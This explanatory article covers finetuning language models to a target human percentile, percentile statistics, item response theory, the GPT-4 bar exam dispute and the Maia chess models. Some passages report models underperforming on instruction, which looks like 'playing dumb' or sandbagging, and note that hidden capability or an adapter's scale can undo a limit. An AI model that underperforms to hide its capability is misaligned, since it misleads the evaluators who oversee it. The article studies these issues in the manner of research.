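# Setting an AI model's capability at a chosen human percentile by finetuning, and measuring whether it worked

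## What it means to set a model at a human percentile

Developers of AI models normally train for the highest score they can get, but a smaller line of research aims for a chosen level, such as the score of an average adult or of a virologist who beats 90% of other virologists. A limited model is one whose makers have deliberately lowered its performance, in general or in one field. They do this mainly by finetuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Does a limited model still do ordinary things as well as an average person? Can finetuning put a model at a chosen percentile of experts, such as the 90th rather than the 60th or the 99th? What measurements would convince an outsider that the model is at that percentile? The evidence on these questions is partial. Chess models have learned to play like people of a known rating, and language models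 have reached a requested fraction of their own score, but no work appears to have set a language model at a verified human percentile.

Several groups want such models, for different reasons. Some safety researchers want to cap a model's ability because they think people can more easily oversee a system no better than a skilled person. Teachers and test-makers want simulated students, so that trainee teachers can practise on them and publishers can try out exam questions before pupils see them. Game designers want opponents that match the player's level. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) mentions uses in education and AI evaluation, and studies Maia-2, a chess model built to reproduce the moves of players at a given rating, including their blunders. Developers of large general models often want only to reduce one dangerous skill and leave the rest unchanged. A safety team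 cares a great deal whether the model still has the stronger ability internally, while a games company has little reason to care.

### Capability and performance

Capability here means the best a model can do on a kind of task when people prompt it well, give it the right tools and, if necessary, train it to show what it can do. Performance is the model's score on a given test under given conditions, and it can be far below capability.

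The distinction between performance and competence is older than AI testing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces it to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what a speaker knows from what the speaker manages to say. Infants, for example, know something about gravity that their poor motor control hides. They drop their toys with no apparent thought of gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating with nothing under it than at one resting on a surface. A test that removes such an obstacle can also confirm that a failure reflects a lack of competence. Researchers who suspected that a chimpanzee lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught one sign language, and it still did not acquire the grammar.

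One sentence of instruction can make a language model score far below its capability without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a set of four-option reasoning questions, and it answered 96.8% correctly. When told to answer at 40% of its ability, it scored 22.4%. An evaluator who saw only that second score would conclude that the model was guessing, since blind guessing yields about 25%. When told to answer at 20%, it scored 1.2%, which is too far below chance for ignorance to explain. The model either avoided answers it could identify or returned no usable answer.

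So a score is evidence about capability and has to be read together with the conditions that produced it. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI tests, treat the observed result on a question as the model's ability on it, plus shifts due to the phrasing, sampling settings and surrounding context, plus random noise. Classical test theory treats a person's errors as noise that averages out over many questions. The shifts in a model's results are systematic, so a longer test under the same bad conditions makes the score more precise but doesn't correct it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a definition from philosophy on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Under that definition, a failed test doesn't settle whether the system has the capability.

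The clause about training needs care, because enough training will teach a model a skill it never had. One way to avoid this is to retrain only a small part of the model. Jiao and colleagues took chess positions that Maia-2 gets badly wrong at low skill settings and right at high ones. In the lowest skill band, it found the best move 14.4% of the time. After they retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the model's parameters, it found the best move in 82.8% of fresh positions. Because the change was so small, most of what the model needed to find the better moves must already have been in the part they didn't retrain.

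A single score can also hide the difference between consistent and occasional failure. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that attempts ten tasks four times each. Suppose it solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. Its pass rate is 60%, and more attempts will not help. Another model might also average 60% by solving nine of the ten tasks on two or three of the four attempts. Keeping the best attempt at each task would raise the second model's score to 90%. This difference may be small for a simulated student, but it is serious if the percentile is meant as a ceiling on capability, because a user can always retry.

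### Percentile ranks and the people behind them

NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, from the American professional body for educational measurement, defines a percentile as the score below which a given percentage of a population's scores fall. It distinguishes this from a percentile rank, which is the percentage of scores below a given score, though people often confuse the two. The 90th percentile is therefore a number of points on some test, and a model reaches it by scoring that many points.

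A model's percentile rank depends on how tied scores are counted. The most common method, according to the testing company ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms*, counts everyone with a lower score plus half of those with the same score. If 200 virologists take a test, and 170 score below the model and 10 tie with it, the model's percentile rank is (170 + 5) / 200, or 87.5%. Some test-makers leave out the ties, which gives 85%, and some count all of them, which gives 90%. On a short test, where many people get the same score, the choice of method can determine whether a model counts as having reached its target.

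A percentile is relative to a reference population, such as all adults, working virologists, or fourteen-year-olds in one country. Test-makers can rarely test everyone in that population, so they estimate its distribution of scores from a norm sample, the people who actually took the test. The sample can differ greatly from the population. NCME uses a separate term, user norms, for statistics on whoever happened to take a test, including self-selected volunteers, because such a group doesn't represent a well-defined population. A limited model's target percentile is the share of a named reference population that the model should match or outperform. The population must be named because the same score can be at different percentiles in different populations. For example, a middling virologist would presumably be near the top of all adults on a virology exam. ETS warns that percentile ranks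 are comparable only when they come from the same group on the same test.

The same gap in percentiles can also represent different gaps in performance. ETS points out that going from the 90th to the 95th percentile nearly always takes a bigger gain in performance than going from the 45th to the 55th. If scores follow a bell curve, the first step is about 0.36 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) and the second about 0.25. Near the top, a small error in percentile can therefore correspond to a sizeable error in skill. On the same curve, a finetuned model that overshoots by 0.1 standard deviations lands at the 54th percentile if the target was the 50th, but only between the 91st and 92nd if the target was the 90th.

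### Three targets that are easy to confuse

A request for "60%" could mean 60% of the questions right, 60% of the model's usual score, or a better score than 60% of people. On a 100-question test where the model normally gets 90 right, the first reading means 60 correct answers and the second means 54. The score needed for the third depends on who else took the test.

A fraction of the model's own best score is the easiest target to set, because it requires only the model and a test. Gan and colleagues use this target with a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The base model scored 90.2% on the reasoning questions, so a request for 60% meant a score of about 54%. For a model that starts at 97%, the same request means about 58%. Because the target rises with the starting model's score, a developer who holds every new release to "60% of full strength" will ship stronger limited models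 each year as the starting models improve.

Matching another model is a different goal from matching a human percentile. The limited model should behave like a weak reference, which is a naturally less capable model. Gan and colleagues use a smaller Qwen model as the reference. Besides total scores, they compare difficulty profiles (how accuracy falls from easy questions to hard ones) and which wrong answers the two models give. This is a stricter test than comparing total scores alone. But a small language model won't necessarily fail where a person with the same score would.

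Of the three targets, only a percentile of people compares the model with humans, and it requires scores from a norm sample of people who answered the same questions under comparable conditions. A score of 54% might be below most adults on an easy test and above nearly every specialist on a hard one. Without the human scores, we can't tell what percentile a model's score corresponds to, however precisely we can set that score.

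### Finetuning, adapters and distillation

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little after each prediction to make the correct continuation more likely. This can take months for a large commercial model. Finetuning continues the adjustment on a much smaller set of examples for a specific purpose, typically in minutes to hours (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). Developers usually finetune a model to improve it, for instance to get better answers to medical questions, but finetuning makes the output resemble the examples whatever their quality. If the examples are the work of a mediocre student, the output drifts toward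 mediocre work.

An adapter finetunes a model without changing its original weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The weights in one layer of a model form a large table, W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the layer computes with W + s·BA, where s sets the strength of the addition. Only B and A change during training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the thin tables are 32 entries wide, B and A together contain about 1.6% as many numbers as W. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins, and that the developer usually adds the product permanently to W after training. The developer normally picks s once, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, but Gan and colleagues adjust it after training. Setting it to 0 restores the original model, 1 applies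 the adapter as trained, and values above 1 take the change further than training did. This makes an adapter attractive for hitting a target score, but it also lets whoever controls s remove the limit on the model's capability.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. The teacher is usually the stronger model. Typically, a large model writes worked solutions and a smaller one learns to produce similar ones, which is cheaper than paying people to write them. Gan and colleagues reverse the direction by training a newer Qwen model with 4 billion weights, through an adapter, on the answers of one with 1.7 billion, including its mistakes. A model can also train on records of what people of a certain level wrote or played, which makes those people its teachers in a loose sense. These records are the only one of the two sources that ties the training to a human level. They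 are also scarcer, since a weaker model can generate as many examples as needed at almost no cost.

### Item response theory

A percentage of correct answers treats all questions alike. Item response theory, or IRT, does not. It is a statistical model that puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale, and it is routine in large exams. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

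P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The question's discrimination, a, describes how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, according to ETS. When a is large, the chance of a correct answer rises steeply over a narrow range of ability.

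Suppose abilities in the reference population follow a bell curve, with θ = 0 at the average and one unit equal to one standard deviation. A person at the 90th percentile then has θ = 1.28. For the average person on a hard question with b = 1 and a = 1.5, a(θ − b) = 1.5 × (0 − 1) = −1.5, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or 18%. The same calculation for the 90th percentile, and for an easy question with b = −1, gives the rest of this table.

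| | Easy question (b = −1) | Hard question (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person (θ = 0) | 82% | 18% |
| 90th percentile (θ = 1.28) | 97% | 60% |

The hard question accounts for most of the difference between these two people. The table also shows how a model can have the right total score but the wrong ability. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the average person gets half of them right. A limited model that gets half of the easy ones and half of the hard ones right has the same total, but no value of θ produces that pattern. The model misses questions that almost everyone gets right and solves ones that most people cannot. Jo and Wilson add that when questions differ in discrimination, two models with identical accuracy can receive different ability estimates, depending on which questions they missed.

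The formula assumes that one number, θ, can summarize a test-taker's ability across the whole test. This assumption fits people better than language models, which are often far above people on some tasks and below them on others. A single θ averages out these differences. Versions of the formula with several abilities exist, but they need more questions and more data.

Classical IRT also needs many test-takers to estimate how hard each question is. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that AI has reduced this need, because language models can cheaply rate a question's difficulty from a written rubric and an AI system can answer thousands of questions, which a person cannot. This helps to rank questions and compare models, but finding the 90th percentile of virologists still requires answers from actual virologists, because a rubric can't show how many of them get a question right.

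## From a percentile to a target score: choosing the people and the scale

Before finetuning a model to the 90th percentile of virologists, a developer has to convert that percentile into a test score. To do this, the developer defines the population, tests a sample of it under the conditions the model will face, estimates how scores are distributed across the whole population, and reads off the score at the chosen percentile. The last step is arithmetic, and nearly all the disagreement in the literature concerns the first three.

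### From a named population to a number of points

The phrase "human level" doesn't specify which humans. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no standard set of tasks or budget of resources for comparing anything with them. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly objects that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions. Both papers are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loosely defined goal of a system that can do most of the mental work people can do. Vagueness about the reference population complicates debate over whether AGI has arrived, but it makes finetuning a model to a human level impossible, because there is no score to aim at.

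The people in the sample should take the test under the same conditions as the model. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in Google DeepMind's framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, ask for the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and tools. Tools can change what a question measures. For example, a question about a historical event tests searching instead of memory if the person has a browser. But taking tools away isn't always fair. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, argue that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would not be very informative, since the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. Some conditions are also impossible to match. Lawyers sit the bar exam without books, but Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, regards a language model as effectively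 taking it open-book, because the model has absorbed a huge body of text in training.

The sample's scores then have to stand in for the population's. If graduates make up a third of the population but half of the sample, each graduate's score should count for two-thirds of a person and everyone else's for one and a third. After that the developer can simply rank the scores: among 200 equally weighted people, the 90th percentile lies between the 20th and 21st highest. Or the developer can fit a curve. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the target score is

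T = μ + zσ

where z is 0 for the 50th percentile, 1.28 for the 90th and 2.33 for the 99th. A fitted curve draws on everybody's score, which makes it steadier in a small sample. Its weakness is at the top, where the answer depends on real scores thinning out the way a bell curve does.

Suppose all adults average 30 out of 100 on a biology test, science graduates average 45, and working specialists average 66, with a standard deviation of 12 in each group. (These numbers are invented.) The formula then gives the following.

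| Population | Average score | Percentile of a model scoring 60 | Score needed for the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 30 | 99th | 45 |
| Science graduates | 45 | 89th | 60 |
| Working specialists | 66 | 31st | 81 |

A developer who promised only "the 90th percentile" could defend any of the three scores in the last column. A model held to 45 points would be far below nearly every specialist, and one held to 81 would be above almost all adults.

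### The dispute over GPT-4's bar exam score

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for lawyers in many US states, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The score was 298 out of 400. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and Martínez couldn't find a source for the figure in OpenAI's technical report. The researchers who ran the simulation had mentioned in a footnote that the score was near the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting.

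Martínez found that the figure fits charts from the February exam in Illinois, and that February is an odd month to choose because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers. So Martínez recalculated the percentile for other groups.

For July takers there was another Illinois chart. For first-time takers there was only an average, 287.6, and Martínez had to infer the spread. If a known share of people fall below a known pass mark x, the standard deviation is (x − μ)/z, where z is the point on the bell curve that cuts off that share. Pass rates from New York supplied the missing number, and the result comes to about 35 points. To compare the model with qualified lawyers, Martínez then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. If F(s) is the share of first-timers scoring below s, the percentile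 among those who passed is

(F(s) − F(270)) / (1 − F(270))

About 64% of first-timers score below 300 and 31% score below the passing score of 270, so a score of 300 is higher than (0.64 − 0.31)/0.69, or 48%, of passing scores. Reversing the calculation gives the score a developer would have to aim for to match a chosen percentile.

| Comparison group | Percentile of a score of 300 | Score at the 50th percentile | Score at the 90th percentile |
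|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois) | 90th | 264 | 300 |
| July takers (Illinois) | 70th | 282 | 320 |
| First-time takers (estimated) | 64th | 288 | about 332 |
| People who passed (estimated) | 48th | about 301 | about 340 |

GPT-4's score of 298 is at the 68th percentile of July takers, the 62nd of first-timers and the 45th of those who passed. Martínez's abstract gives 48th for the last group, which is the table's figure for a score of 300. A developer who wanted a model at the 90th percentile of lawyers and relied on the February chart would have stopped at 300, leaving the model slightly below the median lawyer.

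The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' news story *Stellar or so-so?*. The recalculation is less certain because it assumes a bell curve and takes the spread of scores from a single state. Martínez also criticizes how the original team graded the essays, so the 298 is open to some doubt, although the multiple-choice half replicated almost exactly (75.6% correct against 75.7%). The ordering of the last two rows doesn't depend on these details, because removing people who failed can only lower the percentile of a passing score.

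### Levels defined by percentile

Much of the current talk of AI "at the 90th percentile" goes back to the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed. A system is Emerging at a task if it is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and Competent if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. It is Expert at the 90th percentile, Exceptional (originally called Virtuoso) at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone.

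"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, they are people literate and fluent in English. The reference population therefore changes with the task and shrinks as the task gets more specialized. A Competent model would match a middling essayist at essays and a middling virologist at virology. No single person is like that, and the average adult knows almost nothing about virology. Someone who wants an "average" model therefore has to decide whether they mean average among the people skilled at each task or average among all adults.

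Morris and colleagues also rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI may be Superhuman at some tasks. This makes sense for tracking progress, but a limited model also needs an upper bound, which the levels don't supply. Morris and colleagues don't propose a test either. They leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though they guess that the share will be very high but probably below 100%.

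In their 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They propose giving people and models the same tasks for each faculty and reporting the percentage of people the model outperforms. Unlike Morris and colleagues, they use the same people throughout, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a US high-school diploma). Their reason is that real-world work draws on knowledge people usually acquire through formal schooling and only fully develop as adults.

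That is a usable definition of an ordinary educated adult. It presumably sets a somewhat higher bar than the average of all adults, since it leaves out people with less schooling. It doesn't help set expert percentiles, because a representative sample of a few thousand adults might not include any virologists.

Burnell and colleagues' framework is still a plan, and the profiles they show are of hypothetical systems. They say good tests are scarcest for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also give reasons to distrust a measured percentile even once the tests exist: the tasks may be poor or too similar, they may measure something other than the faculty they are named after, and a model may give quite different answers when it repeats a task.

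### Stretching the human data

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to get more out of existing human scores. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of the world's population would answer a given question correctly. They start from questions with published human results, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and a set of open reasoning tests called ICAR. For each question, they tell a language model what the question is, who took it and how many got it right. They then describe the target population and ask the model to estimate that population's success rate, allowing for factors such as age, access to education and how much people forget after leaving school.

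They then put the questions on a logarithmic scale. If a share p of the world would answer correctly, the question's level is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A question that half the world can answer is at level 0.3, so all easier questions fall between 0 and 0.3. The scale separates the top 1% from the top 0.1% well, but someone targeting the average adult would be working within a small range near the bottom.

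The base also differed between abilities. Romero and colleagues compared these estimates with difficulty levels that a language model had assigned from written rubrics. The best-fitting base was about 17 for attention and about 5 for knowledge, so about one person in 290 would correctly answer a level-2 attention question, compared with about one in 26 for a level-2 knowledge question. A model rated at level 2 on both abilities would therefore be at quite different points in the human distribution for each. For comprehension the base was close to 1, meaning that questions with higher rubric levels were hardly any harder for people. For social cognition, where there were few hard questions, the slope was negative.

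Romero and colleagues tested the estimates by giving the language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger test-takers, and asking for the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when the subgroup's rate was used unchanged. On TIMSS, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates correlated with the true rates at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroup's raw rates correlated at about 0.83, so the language models would have ranked the questions better by repeating the rate in the prompt.

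Even the ICAR result comes from a fairly easy test, because the subgroup is part of the sample it is used to predict, and both consist of people who chose or were able to take the ICAR. Nobody knows the true figure for the world's population, and Romero and colleagues report that errors grow with cultural distance. Small errors also matter more for hard questions. If the true rate is 5% and the estimate can be off by 3 percentage points either way, the question could be placed anywhere from level 1.1 to 1.7.

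The success rate on each question also doesn't determine the score at a given percentile of people. Imagine ten questions, each of which 10% of people get right. If it is the same 10% every time, a person in the top tenth scores ten out of ten. If success on each question is independent, the person at the 90th percentile scores two. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know how individual people did across the whole test, which published results often omit.

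The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, took a different shortcut by extending the "Rosetta Stone" method of researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. That method puts AI models and benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty, even when the models have taken different tests. The Lab added groups of people to the database as if they were models, using human scores from the literature. On technical and scientific tests, this placed average people at 0.55, skilled generalists (for example, people with PhDs in another field) at 1.54, domain experts at 2.54, committees of experts at 2.97 and top performers at 4.53.

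The order looks right, but the Lab got it only after removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38, average people ranked above the experts. A test counts as difficult on this scale if AI models do badly on it, and models have historically done badly on common-sense questions that people find easy. Most of the scores for average people come from such tests, including SimpleBench, where nine non-specialists got 83.7%. The generalists' scores come almost entirely from hard science exams like GPQA Diamond, where PhD-level people working outside their own field got 21.9%. So average people got credit for doing well on "hard" tests and had no results on the hard science exams to lower their rank. When the Lab filled some of the gaps with made-up but plausible scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average people, who still ranked too high.

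Removing the awkward benchmarks solves the problem only for technical subjects, and the remaining data is thin, with two to four scores for most groups. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the skilled generalist group is one computer science PhD student, who scored 40%, and the top performer group is one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90%. Both scores are for the whole benchmark, but the Lab uses them for the hardest level. Two sets of experts scored 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, so a developer aiming for "expert level" on that test has two possible targets more than 11 points apart. Each position on the scale is a single number for a whole group, which suggests roughly where a typical expert is. Finding the 90th percentile of experts would also require knowing how much experts differ from each other, and the scale doesn't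 include that information.

### Experts tested in their own specialities

A virologist who studies influenza may know little about growing herpesviruses. If all the experts in a sample take the same exam, most of them will be answering outside their speciality most of the time, and their scores will understate their expertise in their own work. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) avoids this by giving each expert questions from their own areas. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model called Beam, describes this test and a sister test on human pathogens that uses the same approach. The organization SecureBio reports that a score of 31% on the sister test is above the median for expert biologists on questions tailored to their fields.

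The median expert scored 31% or less on questions in their own field, so a model can get two-thirds of the questions wrong and still outscore a typical expert. A developer who saw only a score of 31% might well conclude that the model was harmless.

Tailored questions complicate the target score because each expert answers a different set, and an expert whose questions happened to be easy may score twice as high as an equally good colleague. The natural solution is to have the model answer each expert's set and to define its percentile as the share of experts it beats. With 40 experts, a model at the 90th percentile beats 36 of them and loses to 4. This is a good target, but it doesn't give a developer a single score to tune towards. The Beam report cautions that the experts' median of 31% comes from subsets of the questions, so comparing it with a model's score on the whole test gives only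 an approximation. The median also marks only the 50th percentile, and locating the 90th requires the experts' individual scores.

Missing detail of this kind is common. In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations. As Romero and colleagues summarize the review, they found small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no reporting of uncertainty. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, they concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support comparisons between people and AI. Wei and colleagues also recommend a checklist for describing the people and the testing.

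A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), sets out what such documentation involves. A developer's report should give:

- the number of people tested, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them;
- statistics on their performance, with a reason if the summary measure is neither the mean nor the one used for the model;
- the conditions of the test, including the resources people could use;
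- any differences between the people's test and the model's.

If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

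A report that fully complies with the standard might still not give enough information to set a percentile. It can comply by reporting an average and a sample size, but setting a target at the 90th percentile also requires the spread of scores, and preferably every participant's score.

### Why an uneven model has no single percentile

Compared with first-time takers of the bar exam, GPT-4 ranked at the 62nd percentile overall, but at the 79th on the multiple-choice half and the 42nd on the essays. Compared with people who had passed, it ranked at the 69th on multiple choice and the 15th on the essays, an even wider gap. Its percentile varied this much even between two halves of one exam in one profession, which are about as closely related as any two tests are likely to be.

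A single percentile, like the single θ of item response theory, describes people better than AI models because people's abilities tend to go together. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, we can safely assume that a person who solves a PhD-level chemistry problem can also answer a common-sense question about space or time. This assumption routinely fails for AI models, so their overall percentile depends heavily on the choice of tests. The same GPT-4 model would have ranked higher if the tests had included more multiple-choice questions and lower if they had included more essays.

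A developer can respond by combining the abilities into a composite score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 3 out of 10 for speed, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. The 57% is a share of the marks for what a well-educated adult can do, not a percentile. To convert it to a percentile, a developer would need a sample of people to take all ten sets of tests. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have what amounts to amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

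For a limited model, the danger is the opposite, that an average hides its strong abilities. A model at the 99th percentile in knowledge, the 85th in reasoning, the 40th in planning and the 16th in attention has an average rank of 60. A developer aiming for the 60th percentile could report success without changing the model, which would still know more than 99% of people. Averaging ranks is crude, but averaging scores also lets weak abilities offset strong ones. The weak abilities may not limit the strong ones for long, either. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst parts, but they also describe how developers work around those parts, for example by using a very long input in place of long-term memory. A person using the model can also do the planning themselves and rely on the model only for knowledge.

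Setting a percentile for each ability, as in Burnell and colleagues' profiles, avoids the trade-off. This is the most informative option but the hardest to achieve, because the developer needs human scores for every ability and has to reach all the targets at once. In the example, targeting the 60th percentile for every ability means lowering two abilities and raising the other two, and deliberately making a model worse doesn't help with the two that need to rise.

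Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching the capabilities of at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but a model exactly at the median on all ten would match or beat far fewer than half of people on every faculty at once, because few people are below the median on everything. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be below the median on all ten, and if the abilities were unrelated, only one in 1,024. A model at the median on everything would also be unlike most people, because hardly anyone is average at everything.

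The remaining option is to cap every ability at the 60th percentile and set no minimum. In the example, knowledge and reasoning come down to 60, while planning and attention stay at 40 and 16. The result is a worse assistant than an average person, and it would make a poor simulated student because its weaknesses wouldn't look like a real student's. But if the concern is one dangerous skill, this is the only one of these options that directly limits it, and it requires human scores only for the abilities that might exceed the cap.

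The effect of a cap depends on how finely the developer divides abilities. A model held to the 60th percentile in "problem solving" could be at the 95th in virology if low scores in other areas, such as plumbing, offset it. Morris and colleagues worry about a related case, in which a system becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. A cap meant to prevent misuse in virology has to apply to virology specifically, and the norm sample has to include virologists.

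## Training on players of one skill level: the evidence from chess

Online chess sites rate everyone who plays on them, which removes most of the work of turning a percentile into a target score. Chess also allows a check that written exams don't, because a model can play thousands of games against rated people and get a rating on the same scale as theirs.

Other features of the game help too. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, point out that chess programs overtook the best people by 2005, so a program's own limits don't restrict which human level it can imitate. Online players range from beginners to the world champion. They played over a billion games in 2019, and the sites recorded each position, each move and the time each move took.

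### From a rating to a percentile

Chess ratings go back to the physicist Arpad Elo. In Elo's system, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a player rated 1500 against one rated 1300, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and E is 1 / (1 + 0.316), or 76%. After the game, the site raises the rating of whoever did better than expected and lowers the other. This is item response theory with opponents in place of questions: an opponent's rating is the difficulty, and all opponents have the same discrimination.

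Researchers rate a model by inverting the formula. If the model scores a share p of the points against opponents whose ratings average r, its performance rating is r + 400 log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). For example, a model that scores 75% against opponents averaging 1500 has a performance rating of 1691.

A rating's percentile is the percentage of a site's players rated below it. Most of the research uses Lichess, a free site whose rating system, Glicko-2, descends from Elo. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave its average rating as 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000, so a model at the 90th percentile needed a rating of 2000. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) puts a rating of 2500 at the 99.6th percentile, and *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) puts 1100 at roughly the 20th. That last figure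 fits poorly with the 2020 ones, since a bell curve through them would put 1100 somewhere between the 9th and 13th percentiles. Perhaps the distribution isn't bell-shaped, or many weaker players joined in the meantime. A developer would have to use the distribution at the time of the test.

These percentiles are what NCME calls user norms, because Lichess's players chose to play there. The median Lichess player is probably much better than the median adult who knows the rules. Lichess also keeps separate ratings for different speeds of play, so any target percentile has to be for a particular speed.

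### Maia: nine networks for nine rating bands

Programmers were weakening chess programs long before anyone trained one on ordinary players. They usually limit how far ahead the program searches, or make it choose moves that are worse than the best one by a set amount. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes how a weak amateur experiences such a program, which gives away a bishop for a pawn and then plays like a grandmaster for the rest of the game. The program may win as often as an average player, but its difficulty profile doesn't match that player's.

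To measure how unlike people these programs are, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted how often a program chose the move that a person had played in a real game, a measure known as move-matching accuracy. They tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, each with a different limit on its search. These matched people's moves 33% to 41% of the time, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best at predicting the moves of fairly weak players. Versions of Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46% of moves, but each did about equally well at every human skill level. Weakening a strong program made it lose more games but did not make its moves more typical of weaker people.

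The alternative, Maia, uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. It consists of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network was trained on 12 million games between players in its band to predict the person's next move. In play, it makes the move it gives the highest probability. It does not search ahead, because searching lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

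The 1100 network's accuracy peaked at 50.8%, and the 1900 network's at 52.9%. Each network was most accurate on players in or near its own skill band and less accurate on weaker and stronger players. This was the first good evidence that training on people of one level can capture something specific to that level.

The 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65% of positions, although a real player rated 1900 would score 99% against one rated 1100. Much of the difference in skill must therefore come from a minority of moves, so a network can reproduce most of a group's moves and still be much stronger or weaker than the group.

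### Why the 1100 network is too strong

Klein reported in 2022 that the 1100 network had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487. The network's Lichess profile, *maia1*, has shown a rating of 1510 in rapid games, which are slower. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1487 scores 90% against one rated 1100. On a bell curve fitted to the 2020 figures, 1487 is at about the 45th percentile, so a developer who trained on 1100-rated players to get a player at the 20th percentile would have got a nearly average one.

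Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, give the reason in a blog post, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. They say that playing the 1100 network is more like playing a committee of 1100-rated players than a single one, because the members' individual mistakes tend to average out.

Suppose that 40% of 1100-rated players find the best move in a position, 30% make one mistake and 30% make another. A network that always plays the most likely move makes no mistakes there, while the players it learned from err 60% of the time. It matches the players' moves 40% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. A network that chose moves at random in the same proportions as the players would have their error rate, but would match their moves only 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). Move-matching accuracy therefore favours always playing the most likely move,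 even when that makes the network stronger than the players it is meant to imitate.

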